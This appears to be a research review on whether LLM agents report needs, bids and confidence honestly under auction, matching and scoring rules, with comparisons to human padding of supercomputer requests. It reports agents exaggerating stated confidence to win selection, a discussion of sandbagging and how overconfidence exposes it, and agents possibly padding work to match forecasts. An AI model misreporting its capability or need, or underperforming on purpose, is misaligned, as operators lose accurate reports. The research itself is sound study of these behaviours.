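In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested whether the difference matters to language models. They ran auctions with three bidders, each with a value between $0 and $49, and aimed for 50 repetitions of each condition. They chose older models that understood the task but still made mistakes. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value. In the clock auction, the price at which a bidder left counts as the bid.

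| Model | Sealed second-price auction | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid too little in the sealed auction, whereas people usually bid too much. The clock auction brought every model's bids closer to its true value, although Gemini improved only slightly. Bidders could not see when their rivals dropped out, so the improvement did not come from extra information.

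Each model wrote a short plan before bidding, and these plans suggest where the mistakes came from. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, but not in a second-price auction. GPT-4o stated such a plan 66% of the time under first-price rules and 68% under second-price rules, so it seems to have applied a familiar strategy without adjusting it to the rule.

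### Explaining why honesty is safe

Zhu and colleagues also tested deferred acceptance, which involves no payments. Four models acting as students ranked four schools. Each model's prompt gave its true preferences, its priority at each school and which schools were generally popular. Popularity should not have affected the ranking.

The researchers measured error as the share of school pairs that a model put in the wrong order. The average across the four models was 4.2%, or about one wrong pair in every four rankings, since a ranking of four schools contains six pairs. The researchers then added different pieces of text to the prompt.

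| Text added to the prompt | Average ranking error |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| A statement that rejections do no harm | 0.2% |
| A description of what follows each acceptance or rejection | 1.7% |
| Advice to think one rejection ahead | 7.8% |
| Advice to think two rejections ahead | 5.1% |
| A question about what the other students will do | 5.1% |
| A question about what the other students expect this one to do | 9.1% |
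| An instruction to be averse to risk | About 18.8% |

The most effective text, also one of the simplest, said that "rejections only redirect, never eliminate", and that a ranking determines the order in which schools consider a student, not whether they consider the student. With this explanation, the models got about one pair wrong in every 80 rankings.

Advice to think harder about the procedure or the other students made the rankings worse, though the effect varied by model. Gemma's error rose from 2.6% to 14.3% when it had to consider what others expected of it, while Gemini's fell slightly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these prompts encourage a model to look for a clever strategy when none exists. An operator who tells an agent to "think strategically" about a truthful rule may therefore get less honest reports.

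Explanations helped in the auctions too, but the evidence is weaker. A statement that the bid determines whether a bidder wins, not what it pays, reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95, counting overbids and underbids alike. A description of the possible outcomes reduced it to $1.29. Neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for all twenty prompts the researchers tried.

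The models' plans did not reliably show whether an explanation had improved their bids. Bids improved after the statement about payment, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its main point. Telling models to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned it from 2% to 43% but barely changed the bids. An operator should therefore check what agents report, not just whether they can explain the rule.

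Zhu and colleagues also tried an obviously strategy-proof version of the school procedure, which is possible only when the schools' priorities follow certain patterns. Instead of submitting a ranking, each student answered questions such as whether a particular school was its favourite among those left. Claude made 16 mistakes in 194 decisions and Gemma made 3 in 210, while the other two models made none. These rates cannot be compared with the ranking errors above, because a wrong answer to one question differs from a wrong pair in a ranking. The mistakes do show that a simple yes-or-no question does not guarantee an honest answer.

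### Stronger models and a change of wording

More capable models had little trouble with the sealed auction. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' average error was $0.03, so explanations and clock-like descriptions could hardly reduce it.

A change of wording could still cause large errors. One version of the prompt described the same second-price rule differently, calling the highest rival bid the "price to win", which the bidder would pay if it bid more. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini kept bidding correctly, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24.

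Claude Sonnet 5 had mistaken the auction for a first-price one. In 145 plans, most of them under this wording, it correctly worked out the standard strategy for a first-price auction with three bidders, which is to bid two-thirds of one's value. An operator who introduces an unfamiliar admission rule should therefore test the exact wording on the models that will use it, including strong ones.

### Honesty under five matching rules

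*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compares rules under which an agent can never gain by lying with rules under which it sometimes can. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each market, five agents ranked five possible partners, such as companies or schools. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible for agents to find lies that would benefit them. The researchers ran 100 trials of each combination of model, rule, setting and set of preferences.

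The five rules were:

- **Random serial dictatorship:** Agents take turns in a random order, and each gets its highest-ranked partner still available.
- **Deferred acceptance:** This is the procedure that the medical graduates used.
- **Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance:** This version reruns the procedure after removing applications that blocked others without helping the agent that made them.
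- **Top trading cycles:** Agents trade their priorities with one another in closed loops.
- **The Boston mechanism:** Acceptances are final at every step, so an agent that fails to get its first choice may find that its second has already gone.

| Rule | Can lying pay? | Honest rankings by the models | Honest rankings by people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |
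| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | Sometimes | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | No | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston mechanism | Yes | Lowest of the five | Often dishonest |

The comparisons between language models and people are closest for deferred acceptance and its adjusted version, because those figures come from two sets of preferences that an earlier experiment also gave to people. The other human figures come from experiments with different instructions.

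The models were almost perfectly honest under the simplest rule, even though they had to submit a full ranking in advance instead of choosing in turn. They were less honest under top trading cycles, which is also strategy-proof but harder to follow. Gemini was honest even less often under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, where lying can sometimes lead to a better outcome. An operator that wants honest reports therefore has reason to choose a rule that is easy to understand as well as strategy-proof.

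Hoshino and colleagues checked who gained from lying by comparing each result with what would have happened if everyone had been honest. Under the Boston mechanism, agents that lied often got a partner they preferred, at the expense of others. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, lying often left the liar worse off, even in markets where the right lie would have helped.

The comparison between deferred acceptance and its adjusted version is in doubt because the paper's example prompt for ordinary deferred acceptance also contains the adjusted version's extra step. This may be a printing error, but if the models received that prompt, the 95% figure does not measure honesty under ordinary deferred acceptance.

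The models may also have benefited from having read about these rules. In some of their reasoning, they mentioned the procedures' names and dominant strategies, which the prompts had not given. Kang and colleagues' admission rule is much less well known, so a model is less likely to recognise it and recall that honesty is best. Wording again made a difference, with GPT-5.2 less honest when the prompt described a job market than when it described admission to schools or nurseries, although the underlying problem was the same.

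### A correct result can hide a false report

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 sealed second-price auctions with each of two small open-weight models. The highest bidder's true value was 90. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

The item went to the right bidder every time with both models. In Albayaydh and Zhao's example, the other two bidders value the item at 40 and 65. If they bid about that much, bids of 75 and 90 both win at the same price. An operator who looked only at who won would have noticed no difference between the models.

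The same would be true of an admission rule that gives every winner the same size slot. If an agent that needs 10 GPUs asks for 15 and still gets in, its false report may have no visible effect until other applicants' needs change. Operators therefore have to test honesty directly, using tasks whose true needs they already know.

Llama 4 Scout at first appeared less honest than it was, because the program that recorded its bids read the first number in each answer instead of the last. Albayaydh and Zhao fixed the error and ran the experiment again.

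### Goals that came from the prompt

In all three studies, the prompt gave the model both its preferences and its goal. Zhu and colleagues, for example, told each bidder what the item was worth to it and how its earnings would be calculated, but nobody paid the models anything. A false report in these experiments is usually a mistake in pursuing an assigned goal rather than an attempt to satisfy the model's own preferences.

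The results therefore apply to agents that act on a user's instructions, and are little evidence about an agent with goals acquired in training. Such an agent might bid perfectly for a user in a test but misreport its need when the allocation affects its own goals.

A trained habit of honesty could also produce truthful reports. Hoshino and colleagues' results are some evidence that habit isn't the full explanation, because the same models lied much more under the Boston mechanism, where lying could benefit them.

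Real stakes could change behaviour too. Rees-Jones and Skowronek could check their experiment against the real match, and students who said they had misreported there also misreported more often in the experiment, by 9.4 percentage points. None of the three studies of language models compares its results with requests that affect real work. The studies also did not train the models on the results of their reports, so they cannot show what a system would learn to report after thousands of real requests.

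### Admission by accepting or declining

Kang and colleagues' admission rule is strategy-proof but not obviously strategy-proof. Suppose an applicant needs 30 GPUs on a cluster of 100. The worst outcome of asking for 30 is getting nothing, while the best outcome of asking for 10 is getting a slot of 50. To see that asking for 10 is never better, the applicant therefore has to compare the two requests at every possible threshold.

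An operator can avoid this by offering slots of a stated size. For example, it could take applicants in a random order and offer each one 25 GPUs until four have accepted. An applicant should accept if it needs 25 or fewer and decline otherwise. It knows what it will get from each answer, so it gains nothing by considering the other applicants. This is a yes-or-no version of the lottery for fixed-size slots, and the operator still has to guess a good size.

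A falling offer can find the size instead:

1. The operator offers every applicant a slot of 100 GPUs.
2. Any applicant that declines leaves for good.
3. If there is room to give everyone who accepted a slot of that size, they receive one and the process ends.
4. Otherwise, the operator reduces the offer by one GPU and asks the remaining applicants again.

With needs of 10, 18, 22, 30 and 50 GPUs, the process ends when the offer reaches 29.

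| GPUs offered | Applicants that accept | Total GPUs required |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 250 |
| 49 | 4 | 196 |
| 30 | 4 | 120 |
| 29 | 3 | 87 |

The three applicants with the smallest needs get 29 GPUs each, close to the 30 each they would get under the admission rule adapted from budget-limited buying.

The falling offer is obviously strategy-proof if a slot below an applicant's need is worthless to it. While the offer is large enough, accepting is no worse than declining, because an applicant that declines gets nothing and one that accepts can still leave later with nothing. Once the offer is too small, later offers will be no larger, so the applicant cannot gain by continuing.

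This version also removes one way to harm a rival. Under Kang and colleagues' rule, the applicant that needs 30 GPUs could overstate its need and push out the one that needs 22. Under the falling offer, the nearest equivalent is leaving early, which only helps the others. If the applicant that needs 30 leaves when the offer is 40, the process ends at 33 GPUs per winner instead of 29.

An applicant can still do harm by staying too long. If the applicants that need 30 and 50 GPUs both keep accepting, the process continues down to 21. By then, the applicant that needs 22 has left, and two of the four slots go to applicants that cannot use them. A small penalty for holding an unusable slot would deter both, as it would under Kang and colleagues' rule.

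Identical copies and false names also remain a problem. Eleven copies that each need 10 GPUs would all accept at 10 and all decline at 9, so nobody would get in, as under the adjusted rule.

Language models may handle these offers well. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that obviously strategy-proof rules suit them because each choice requires looking only a short way ahead. The closest experimental evidence comes from ascending clock auctions, where models also had to compare a private number with a public one. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, losing bidders dropped out within about $1.20 of their value on average, whichever model was bidding.

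The school questions give more reason for caution, because in 13 of its 16 mistakes Claude declined a school that was its best option. An applicant that made this mistake during a falling offer would lose its place for good. The operator could give applicants fewer chances to make it by lowering the offer in larger steps, such as from 50 GPUs to 40, 30, 25 and then 20. The same three applicants would then get in, with 25 GPUs each.

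The operator also learns less about need than it would from honest written requests. In the example, it learns that all three winners can work with 29 GPUs, but not that one of them needs only 10.

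## Experiments: competition for slots, and whether models know what they need

The rules in the previous experiments mostly made honesty the best choice. Zhou and colleagues instead started from a contest that rewards exaggeration, measured how much language models exaggerated, and then tried to remove the incentive to do so. Each agent states how likely its own answer is to be right, so the agents report capability rather than need.

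### Six agents compete for two places

The researchers gave 200 web-search questions to six agents: two running Qwen3-8B, two running Qwen3-4B and two running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent found documents and stated the probability that they were relevant. The researchers froze the documents, the evidence and this initial probability, then asked each agent for a final probability. The two agents with the highest final probabilities would win places, and the system would use their documents.

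| Reward described in the prompt | Average rise in stated confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (a neutral request to report again) | Baseline | 0% |
| A benefit for winning a place | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same benefit, plus a score for accuracy | 0.070 | 51.6% |

The last column shows what share of the agents whose initial probability was too low to win a place gave a final probability that was high enough. With competition alone, nearly all of them ended above the cutoff, and adding the accuracy score prevented this for only about half.

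The initial probabilities were an unsteady measure of the agents' beliefs. Even after the neutral request, they changed by an average of 0.185, up or down. But none of those changes took an agent over the cutoff, so ordinary variation does not explain the 95.8%.

### Why an accuracy score is not enough

The accuracy score is a version of the Brier score, a standard way to grade probabilities. An agent that reports *r* scores 1 − (1 − *r*)² if its answer is right and 1 − *r*² if it is wrong. If the agent believes that its answer is right with probability *q*, its expected score is

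1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *r* = *q*. An agent that overstates its confidence by *d* therefore loses *d*² on average, or *ηd*² if the operator gives the score a weight of *η*. If the lie wins a place worth *b*, it pays whenever

*b* > *ηd*².

Suppose an agent believes its answer has a 60% chance of being right, but needs to report 0.71 to win a place. With a weight of 1, its expected score is 0.7600 if it is honest and 0.7479 if it lies. Lying therefore lowers its expected score by 0.0121 but wins it a place worth 1.

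The operator could deter this agent by raising the weight above 83. But an agent at 0.70 needs to exaggerate by only 0.01, and deterring that lie requires a weight of 10,000. No weight is large enough for every agent, because the gain from crossing the cutoff stays the same while the loss from lying shrinks towards zero as the lie gets smaller.

Zhou and colleagues set both the weight and the benefit at 1, so any lie smaller than 1 was worth telling if it won a place. About half the agents below the cutoff passed up this gain. In a later experiment, a tool showed the agents what each possible report would earn, and 75.3% of them crossed the cutoff. Some agents in the first experiment may therefore have been honest only because they had not worked out the payoffs. If so, more capable models would be less honest under the same score.

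### Two repairs

The first repair, compensated scoring, comes from a 2011 paper by Boutilier. It changes an agent's reward in two ways:

- **Deduction:** An agent that wins a place loses points equal to the benefit of winning it.
- **Audited score:** The operator checks each answer with a fixed probability, such as 30%, whether or not the agent won a place. It divides the score by that probability, so the average score is the same as if it had checked every answer.

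The deduction cancels the benefit of selection. Only the accuracy score remains, and honesty maximises it.

The second repair, audited pivot scoring, keeps both terms and adds two more:

- **Credit for results:** If the operator audits a winning answer and finds that it is right, the agent earns the value of its place, again divided by the audit probability.
- **Charge for displacement:** As in the VCG mechanism, the agent pays for the harm its presence does to the others, judged by their reports.

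Suppose there is one place, worth 1 if the answer that fills it is right. An agent believes it has a 60% chance of being right, and its only rival reports 0.70. If the agent claims 0.71, it takes the place and expects a credit of 0.60, but it loses 0.70 for displacing the rival and 0.0121 in accuracy score. In total, the lie lowers its expected score by 0.112. Under compensated scoring, the same lie lowers it by only 0.0121.

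The difference is greater near the cutoff. If the agent trails its rival by 0.01, overtaking the rival lowers the agent's payoff by about 0.0001 under compensated scoring and 0.0101 under pivot scoring. An agent that calculates its payoffs slightly wrong is therefore less likely to take a place it should not have under pivot scoring.

To test the repairs, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a tool that listed the expected reward for every permitted report without marking the highest.

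| Rule | Average distance from initial probability | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Questions on which the places went as they would have under the initial probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score alone | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both repairs removed nearly all of the exaggeration. Compensated scoring more often gave the places to the right agents in the right order, even though slightly more agents crossed the cutoff. Pivot scoring did better when a program chose the reports and the researchers added random errors to the program's payoff calculations. With errors of about 0.05, the allocation was wrong in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under pivot scoring. Compensated scoring did about as well only when its weight was eight times larger.

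These results show that a model can pick a high number from a list. The researchers did not test either repair without the tool, so the results don't show that a model would work out for itself that honesty was best. The tool also calculated the rewards from the agent's initial probability, so an agent that misreported to its own tool would get a misleading list.

### Whether the points are payments

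The points in this experiment are assigned rewards that Zhou and colleagues described in their prompts, and nobody transferred anything of value. If the agents belonged to outside companies that could exchange points for money, the same rule would be a payment scheme. The operator would then have to fund the rewards, and the rule does not guarantee that charges would cover them.

Both repairs fail if the agent cares about the place but not the points. The deduction then doesn't offset the value of the place, so the agent has the same incentive as in the contest where 95.8% crossed the cutoff.

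Partial indifference also matters. Suppose an agent values each point at a fraction *λ* of what the operator assumes. Under compensated scoring, a lie that wins a place pays if

(1 − *λ*) × *b* > *λ* × *ηd*².

When *b* and *η* are both 1 and *λ* is 0.9, the agent gains from any lie that wins a slot and is smaller than about 0.33. So a small mistake about what the agent values restores the incentive to exaggerate for every agent who falls below the cutoff by less than about a third of the scale.

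Zhou and colleagues found similar fragility when they varied the benefit of winning a place by 5% without changing the deduction. When the deduction was exact, a program that maximised its reward reproduced the honest allocation every time under both rules. With the 5% error, it did so 46.5% of the time under pivot scoring and about 15% of the time under compensated scoring.

### Groups that leave capacity idle

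Competition can also waste capacity when nobody exaggerates. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to finish within four rounds. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server B could finish two jobs per round. Server A was down for the first two rounds, then recovered and could finish six per round. The status report was two rounds old, so it still listed A as unavailable after it recovered.

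In one version, agents running GPT-6 Luna missed 60.9% of their deadlines. When the researchers added 69 words explaining that A might recover, the figure fell to 6.8%. A reminder of similar length about the existing rules reduced it only to 51.6%.

To isolate the cause, the researchers sent every job to B for the first two rounds and then let the remaining 12 agents choose. Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 made 1,152 choices without the explanation and never chose A. The agents had little to lose by trying A, because 12 jobs were competing for two places at B and each had a one-in-six chance of getting one.

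The explanation did not remove all the waste. In the last round of another test, nine jobs remained and every agent saw a record of a successful request to A. The servers could finish eight jobs in total.

| Model | Requests to A, out of 216 | Average jobs finished, out of a possible 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 215 | 6.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 216 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 216 | 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 212 (it refused the other 4) | 6.00 |
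| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69 at most | 4.88 |

Four models crowded onto A and left B almost unused, while Gemini tended to choose the smaller server. The crowding wasn't even in each agent's own interest, because if the other eight chose A, the ninth had a two-in-three chance of a place there but was certain of one at B.

The agents received identical prompts, so they tended to make identical choices. Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for. The average number of jobs finished rose from 6.00 to 7.25 for Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini. When all nine agents in a group shared one number, Sol's average was only 5.12. Haiku kept choosing A in every case.

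The capacity went unused because agents first trusted an old report and then all reacted to new evidence in the same way. This is not evidence that AI agents ask for too little, since every job needed one place and no agent reported an amount.

Even with an admission rule, agents that trust an old report that a cluster is full may not apply, and an operator that sees few requests may conclude that demand is low. Telling agents when capacity could change would help. The crowding is easier to prevent because an operator that collects all nine requests can draw lots for six places on A and two on B.

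### Predicting tokens and running time

A truthful rule works only if applicants know their own needs. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would use to fix each of 500 software problems. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and using more of them costs more. Each model could inspect the code before answering but could not attempt the fix.

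The correlation between predicted and actual token use was never higher than 0.39, so even the best predictions accounted for only about 15% of the variation. All eight models underestimated their use, especially the number of tokens they would read. Predictions improved with each generation of Claude Sonnet from 3.7 to 4.5. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the task itself, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many.

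Some of this error is unavoidable because an agent's token use can vary between runs of the same problem, so it has no single need to report. When Bai and colleagues ran a model four times on the same problem, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and could be up to 30 times the lowest.

Predictions of running time err in the opposite direction. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that estimates made before agentic tasks were 5 to 10 times too long. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on tasks ranging from exam questions to automated research, and found that these newer models still tend to overestimate. The same agent might therefore ask for too few tokens and too much time, so an operator would have to correct each request separately.

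Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told agents how long to work. When they asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked 12.1 times as long and Fable only 1.9 times. Astra's running time depended heavily on the time requested, so it would be a poor measure of the time Astra needed. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs they reviewed, the agent appeared to finish early and then put itself to sleep.

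None of these studies asked models how many GPUs or how much memory a job would need, which is the information a cluster's admission rule would require. Memory may be easier to predict, because an agent can often calculate it from the size of the model it plans to run.

### Predicting success

Models also overestimate what they can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying. Every model was overconfident. Within the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

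*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found the same bias in newer models on tasks that involve running commands on a computer. The table gives approximate results for the easier of its two test sets.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% |

An operator that gave work to the most confident agent would choose Qwen3.5-9B over Tmax-9B, even though Qwen3.5-9B succeeds less often. Neither model had any reason to exaggerate in this experiment.

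*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found even larger errors. Before starting on 100 difficult software tasks, Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 99% chance of success on average, but it solved only 22%. The paper also measured how often a model gave a higher estimate to a task it would solve than to one it would fail. The rate was 64% for Claude Opus 4.5, 62% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 53% for Gemini, compared with 50% for guessing.

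Overconfidence can make a model's sandbagging easier for an operator to notice. Suppose a model can solve 42% of the questions in a test but believes it can solve 80%, and wants to score 40%. It would deliberately fail half the questions it thinks it can solve, and score about 21%. Barkan and colleagues expect such undershooting to be large enough to notice in current models. This protection will weaken as models learn to judge their own abilities.

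### Why a truthful rule cannot correct an honest mistake

Even under a strategy-proof rule, an applicant that is wrong about its need reports its mistaken belief, and the rule treats that report as correct.

Suppose the adjusted version of Kang and colleagues' rule is applied to applicants with needs of 0.10, 0.18, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.50, and the one that needs 0.22 sincerely believes it needs 0.32. That is above its threshold of 0.295, so it loses a slot that would have been large enough, and the applicant that needs 0.30 gets in instead.

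An honest mistake can also harm other applicants as much as a lie. If the applicant that needs 0.30 asks for 0.20 because it believes that is enough, it still displaces the applicant that needs 0.22. A penalty for holding a useless slot would deter lying but wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the mistaken applicant expects the slot to be useful.

Barkan and colleagues tested how mistaken beliefs affect decisions. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could complete half of them. A model with perfect self-knowledge would earn an average of $0.50 per contract. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and earned almost nothing. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5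 became more selective after seeing their earlier failures, and earned more.

This suggests that feedback on past forecasts can improve reports in ways that incentives alone cannot. The operator could also correct the reports. Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of whether finished work was correct, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.42 to 0.01.

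But a correction can create a new incentive to lie. If an operator raises every stated need by 30% to offset underestimates, an applicant that knows it needs 0.26 should report 0.20. The operator would have to explain the correction and ask for uncorrected estimates, which works only if the applicants' errors do not change in response.

### Ranges and staged requests

An applicant that cannot give one accurate number could give a range. Xie and colleagues' service already takes a minimum and a maximum, but these describe how much the task can use, not how uncertain the applicant is about that amount.

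Models currently give ranges that are too narrow when they predict their token use. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked agents for ranges that should contain their actual token use 90% of the time. The ranges agents gave before starting a task contained the actual figure only 52.7% of the time. A separate forecasting program, trained on records of earlier runs, produced ranges that contained it 82.0% of the time, but these were about twice as wide.

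The operator could encourage better ranges by scoring them. A standard penalty for a 90% range is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it. If an agent predicts that it will use 20 to 40 GPU hours and then uses 45, its penalty is 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. If it had predicted 20 to 50, the penalty would have been 30. The penalty discourages ranges that are too narrow or needlessly wide.

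As with audits, the agent could adjust its use to match its forecast. If it predicted at least 20 hours but finished in 12, it could reduce its penalty by doing another eight hours of pointless work.

Staged requests rely less on the first forecast, because the operator grants enough capacity to begin and decides on the rest once the job has produced some evidence. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, once a task was under way, the agents' predicted ranges for their remaining token use were right 77.0% of the time, and the separate program's ranges were right 91.2% of the time. When the researchers replayed 288 recorded runs, stopping them according to the program's updated forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than applying a fixed limit, and the same number of runs reached their recorded end.

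The program needs examples of similar tasks to predict more accurately than the agents themselves. On an unfamiliar type of task, its error during a run was 47% larger than theirs. After 20 examples of that type, its error was 15% smaller than theirs.

Stages also create an incentive problem. If the operator always gives more capacity to a job that has started, applicants will ask for very little at first and request the rest later. The operator can limit this by basing the second grant on a separate forecast and by making started jobs compete with new ones. It then has to abandon some unfinished work.

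Progress reports are less useful for judging whether a job will succeed. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, estimates of success fell during 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's runs and 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's, but they fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. An operator who stopped a run whenever the agent's confidence dropped would also end many that would have succeeded.

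## Observation: requests for computing and power where access is not priced

Language models and people often misjudge what a task will take. Supercomputer centres, companies and electricity networks record what applicants request, and some also record what applicants then use. Comparing the two shows how far requests exceed use when a request costs little or nothing. The records rarely show whether a request was honest, because they do not include the applicant's need.

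Suppose a scientist requests 60 minutes for a simulation that finishes in 20. The record shows 40 unused minutes. But if the same simulation can take 45 minutes when the machine is busy, only 15 of those minutes were clearly unnecessary.

If the operator stops punishing low requests or starts asking for proof, the applicants' response gives some clue to why they were asking for so much, often a better clue than the gap itself.

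### Time limits on supercomputers

On many shared supercomputers, the user sets a time limit for each job, and the scheduler uses these limits to decide what to run when. While a large job waits for enough processors, the scheduler can use the idle ones for smaller jobs whose limits are short enough not to delay it, which is called backfilling. The scheduler kills any job that runs past its limit so that it does not delay the jobs behind it.

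Users therefore have a reason not to ask for too little time, and also a reason not to ask for too much, because a job with a shorter limit fits into more gaps. These schedulers' designers expected accurate estimates as a result, but users' estimates have been very inaccurate.

*Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2015) cites an analysis in which 60% of jobs needed only half the time their users had requested. It also quotes a scientist who always requested an hour for simulations that usually finished in about 20 minutes, because some had taken 45. Other users could unpredictably slow a job down by overloading the shared file system.

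This is sensible because a run that the scheduler kills has to go back in the queue. Suppose one run in ten takes 45 minutes, and a killed run has to wait another 24 hours. A limit of 25 minutes then adds an average of 2.4 hours to the scientist's wait. Asking for an hour is better unless the longer limit delays the job by more than 2.4 hours.

Fear of losing a job seems to explain only part of the padding. Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004) asked users for runtime estimates that the scheduler would not use to kill their jobs, and offered a tangible reward for accuracy. About half of the users improved their estimates, but average accuracy did not rise substantially. The rest of the padding may come from users who do not know how long their jobs will take, or who did not think the reward was worth the effort of working it out.

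Users also round their estimates. In *Modeling user runtime estimates*, Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson (2006) found that 20 values accounted for about 90% of jobs' estimates in records from several parallel computers. Someone who expects a job to take 40 minutes may ask for an hour because an hour is a familiar amount. If people round their requests for GPUs in the same way, ties will be common, and Kang and colleagues' adjusted rule may refuse everyone involved.

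*SafeWall* (2026) examined 540,503 jobs that 1,827 people ran on the American supercomputer Theta between June 2017 and December 2023, and found that users still padded their time requests. It proposes replacing the user's limit with a predicted running time plus a buffer that varies by user.

*Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (2026) tested a similar approach on two systems. Its recommended limits reduced the gap between limits and actual running times by about 20–26%, with fewer than 1% of jobs killed. About three quarters of the gap remained, even though the limits came from a program rather than from users with a reason to exaggerate. Better predictions might narrow the gap further, but a large one can clearly occur without dishonesty.

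Using predictions also means that users no longer submit reports they could falsify. They can still influence the record the program predicts from, for example by letting jobs run longer than necessary.

### Grants of free computing time

Public programmes that give researchers thousands of free computing hours have more opportunity to test a request. Technical reviewers can ask applicants to show how they calculated the hours they requested, although the reviewers for Isambard-AI's open call did not score that part of the application. A pilot run, which UKRI in effect required for its Innovator awards, provides better evidence than a calculation.

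A pilot run can show how much computing one experiment takes, but not how many experiments a group needs. Suppose one experiment takes 500 GPU hours and the group asks for 300,000. The pilot does not show whether the group needs all 600 experiments or could answer its question with 200. How many it needs is a scientific judgement, and the applicant usually knows more about it than the reviewers do.

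A programme can also take back hours that a project has not used by a set date. This frees them for other projects, but it gives a project a reason to use up its hours on experiments of little value before that date. It also penalises a group that asked for the right amount but started late because its software wasn't ready.

### Limits inside company clusters

In a large company's cluster, the person who runs a program often sets a limit on the processors and memory it can use. If the program exceeds its limit, the cluster may slow it down or kill it. *Autopilot*, a 2020 paper about Google's clusters, reports that people therefore ask for more than their programs need, which wastes a great deal of capacity in total.

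Google responded by letting software set the limits, using records of each program's past behavior. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) reports that programs managed this way accounted for over 48% of the resources used across Google's clusters at the time. On average, they left 23% of the capacity within their limits unused, compared with 46% for programs whose limits people had set. At those rates, a program that uses 54 gigabytes of memory would have a limit of about 70 gigabytes if software set it and 100 if a person did.

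The programs managed by the software also ran into serious memory problems a tenth as often. If people had padded their requests in proportion to real risks, smaller limits should have led to more failures. It seems more likely that they padded some programs far too much and others too little because they did not know what each program needed. The comparison was not controlled, however, and the programs that people still managed by hand may have been harder to predict.

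Even accurate requests would leave capacity idle. Suppose one program needs 60 processors in the morning and 10 at night, and another needs 10 in the morning and 60 at night. Honest requests for their peak needs add up to 120, but the two programs never use more than 70 at once. An operator that compared total requests with total use would find a gap of 50, although neither owner had overstated their needs.

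Operators can exploit this by admitting more work than the limits appear to allow. Bashir, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Take it to the Limit*, predicted the highest combined use on each machine instead of adding up the limits. When they tried this in Google's data centres, it raised usable processor capacity by 10–16%. The risk is that several programs peak together and the machine doesn't have enough capacity for all of them.

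Credit schedulers such as Karma, published in 2023, let users decide how much to request but reward them for releasing spare capacity, as LendRecoup does. In its designers' tests on production workloads, Karma greatly reduced differences in performance between users without lowering the system's overall performance.

This is good evidence that credits can make sharing fairer, but weaker evidence that they make people honest. The users in such records had no Karma credits to gain or lose, so they had no reason to adapt their demands to the scheme. Zahedi and Freeman also note that nobody has proved whether Karma, like LendRecoup, is online strategy-proof.

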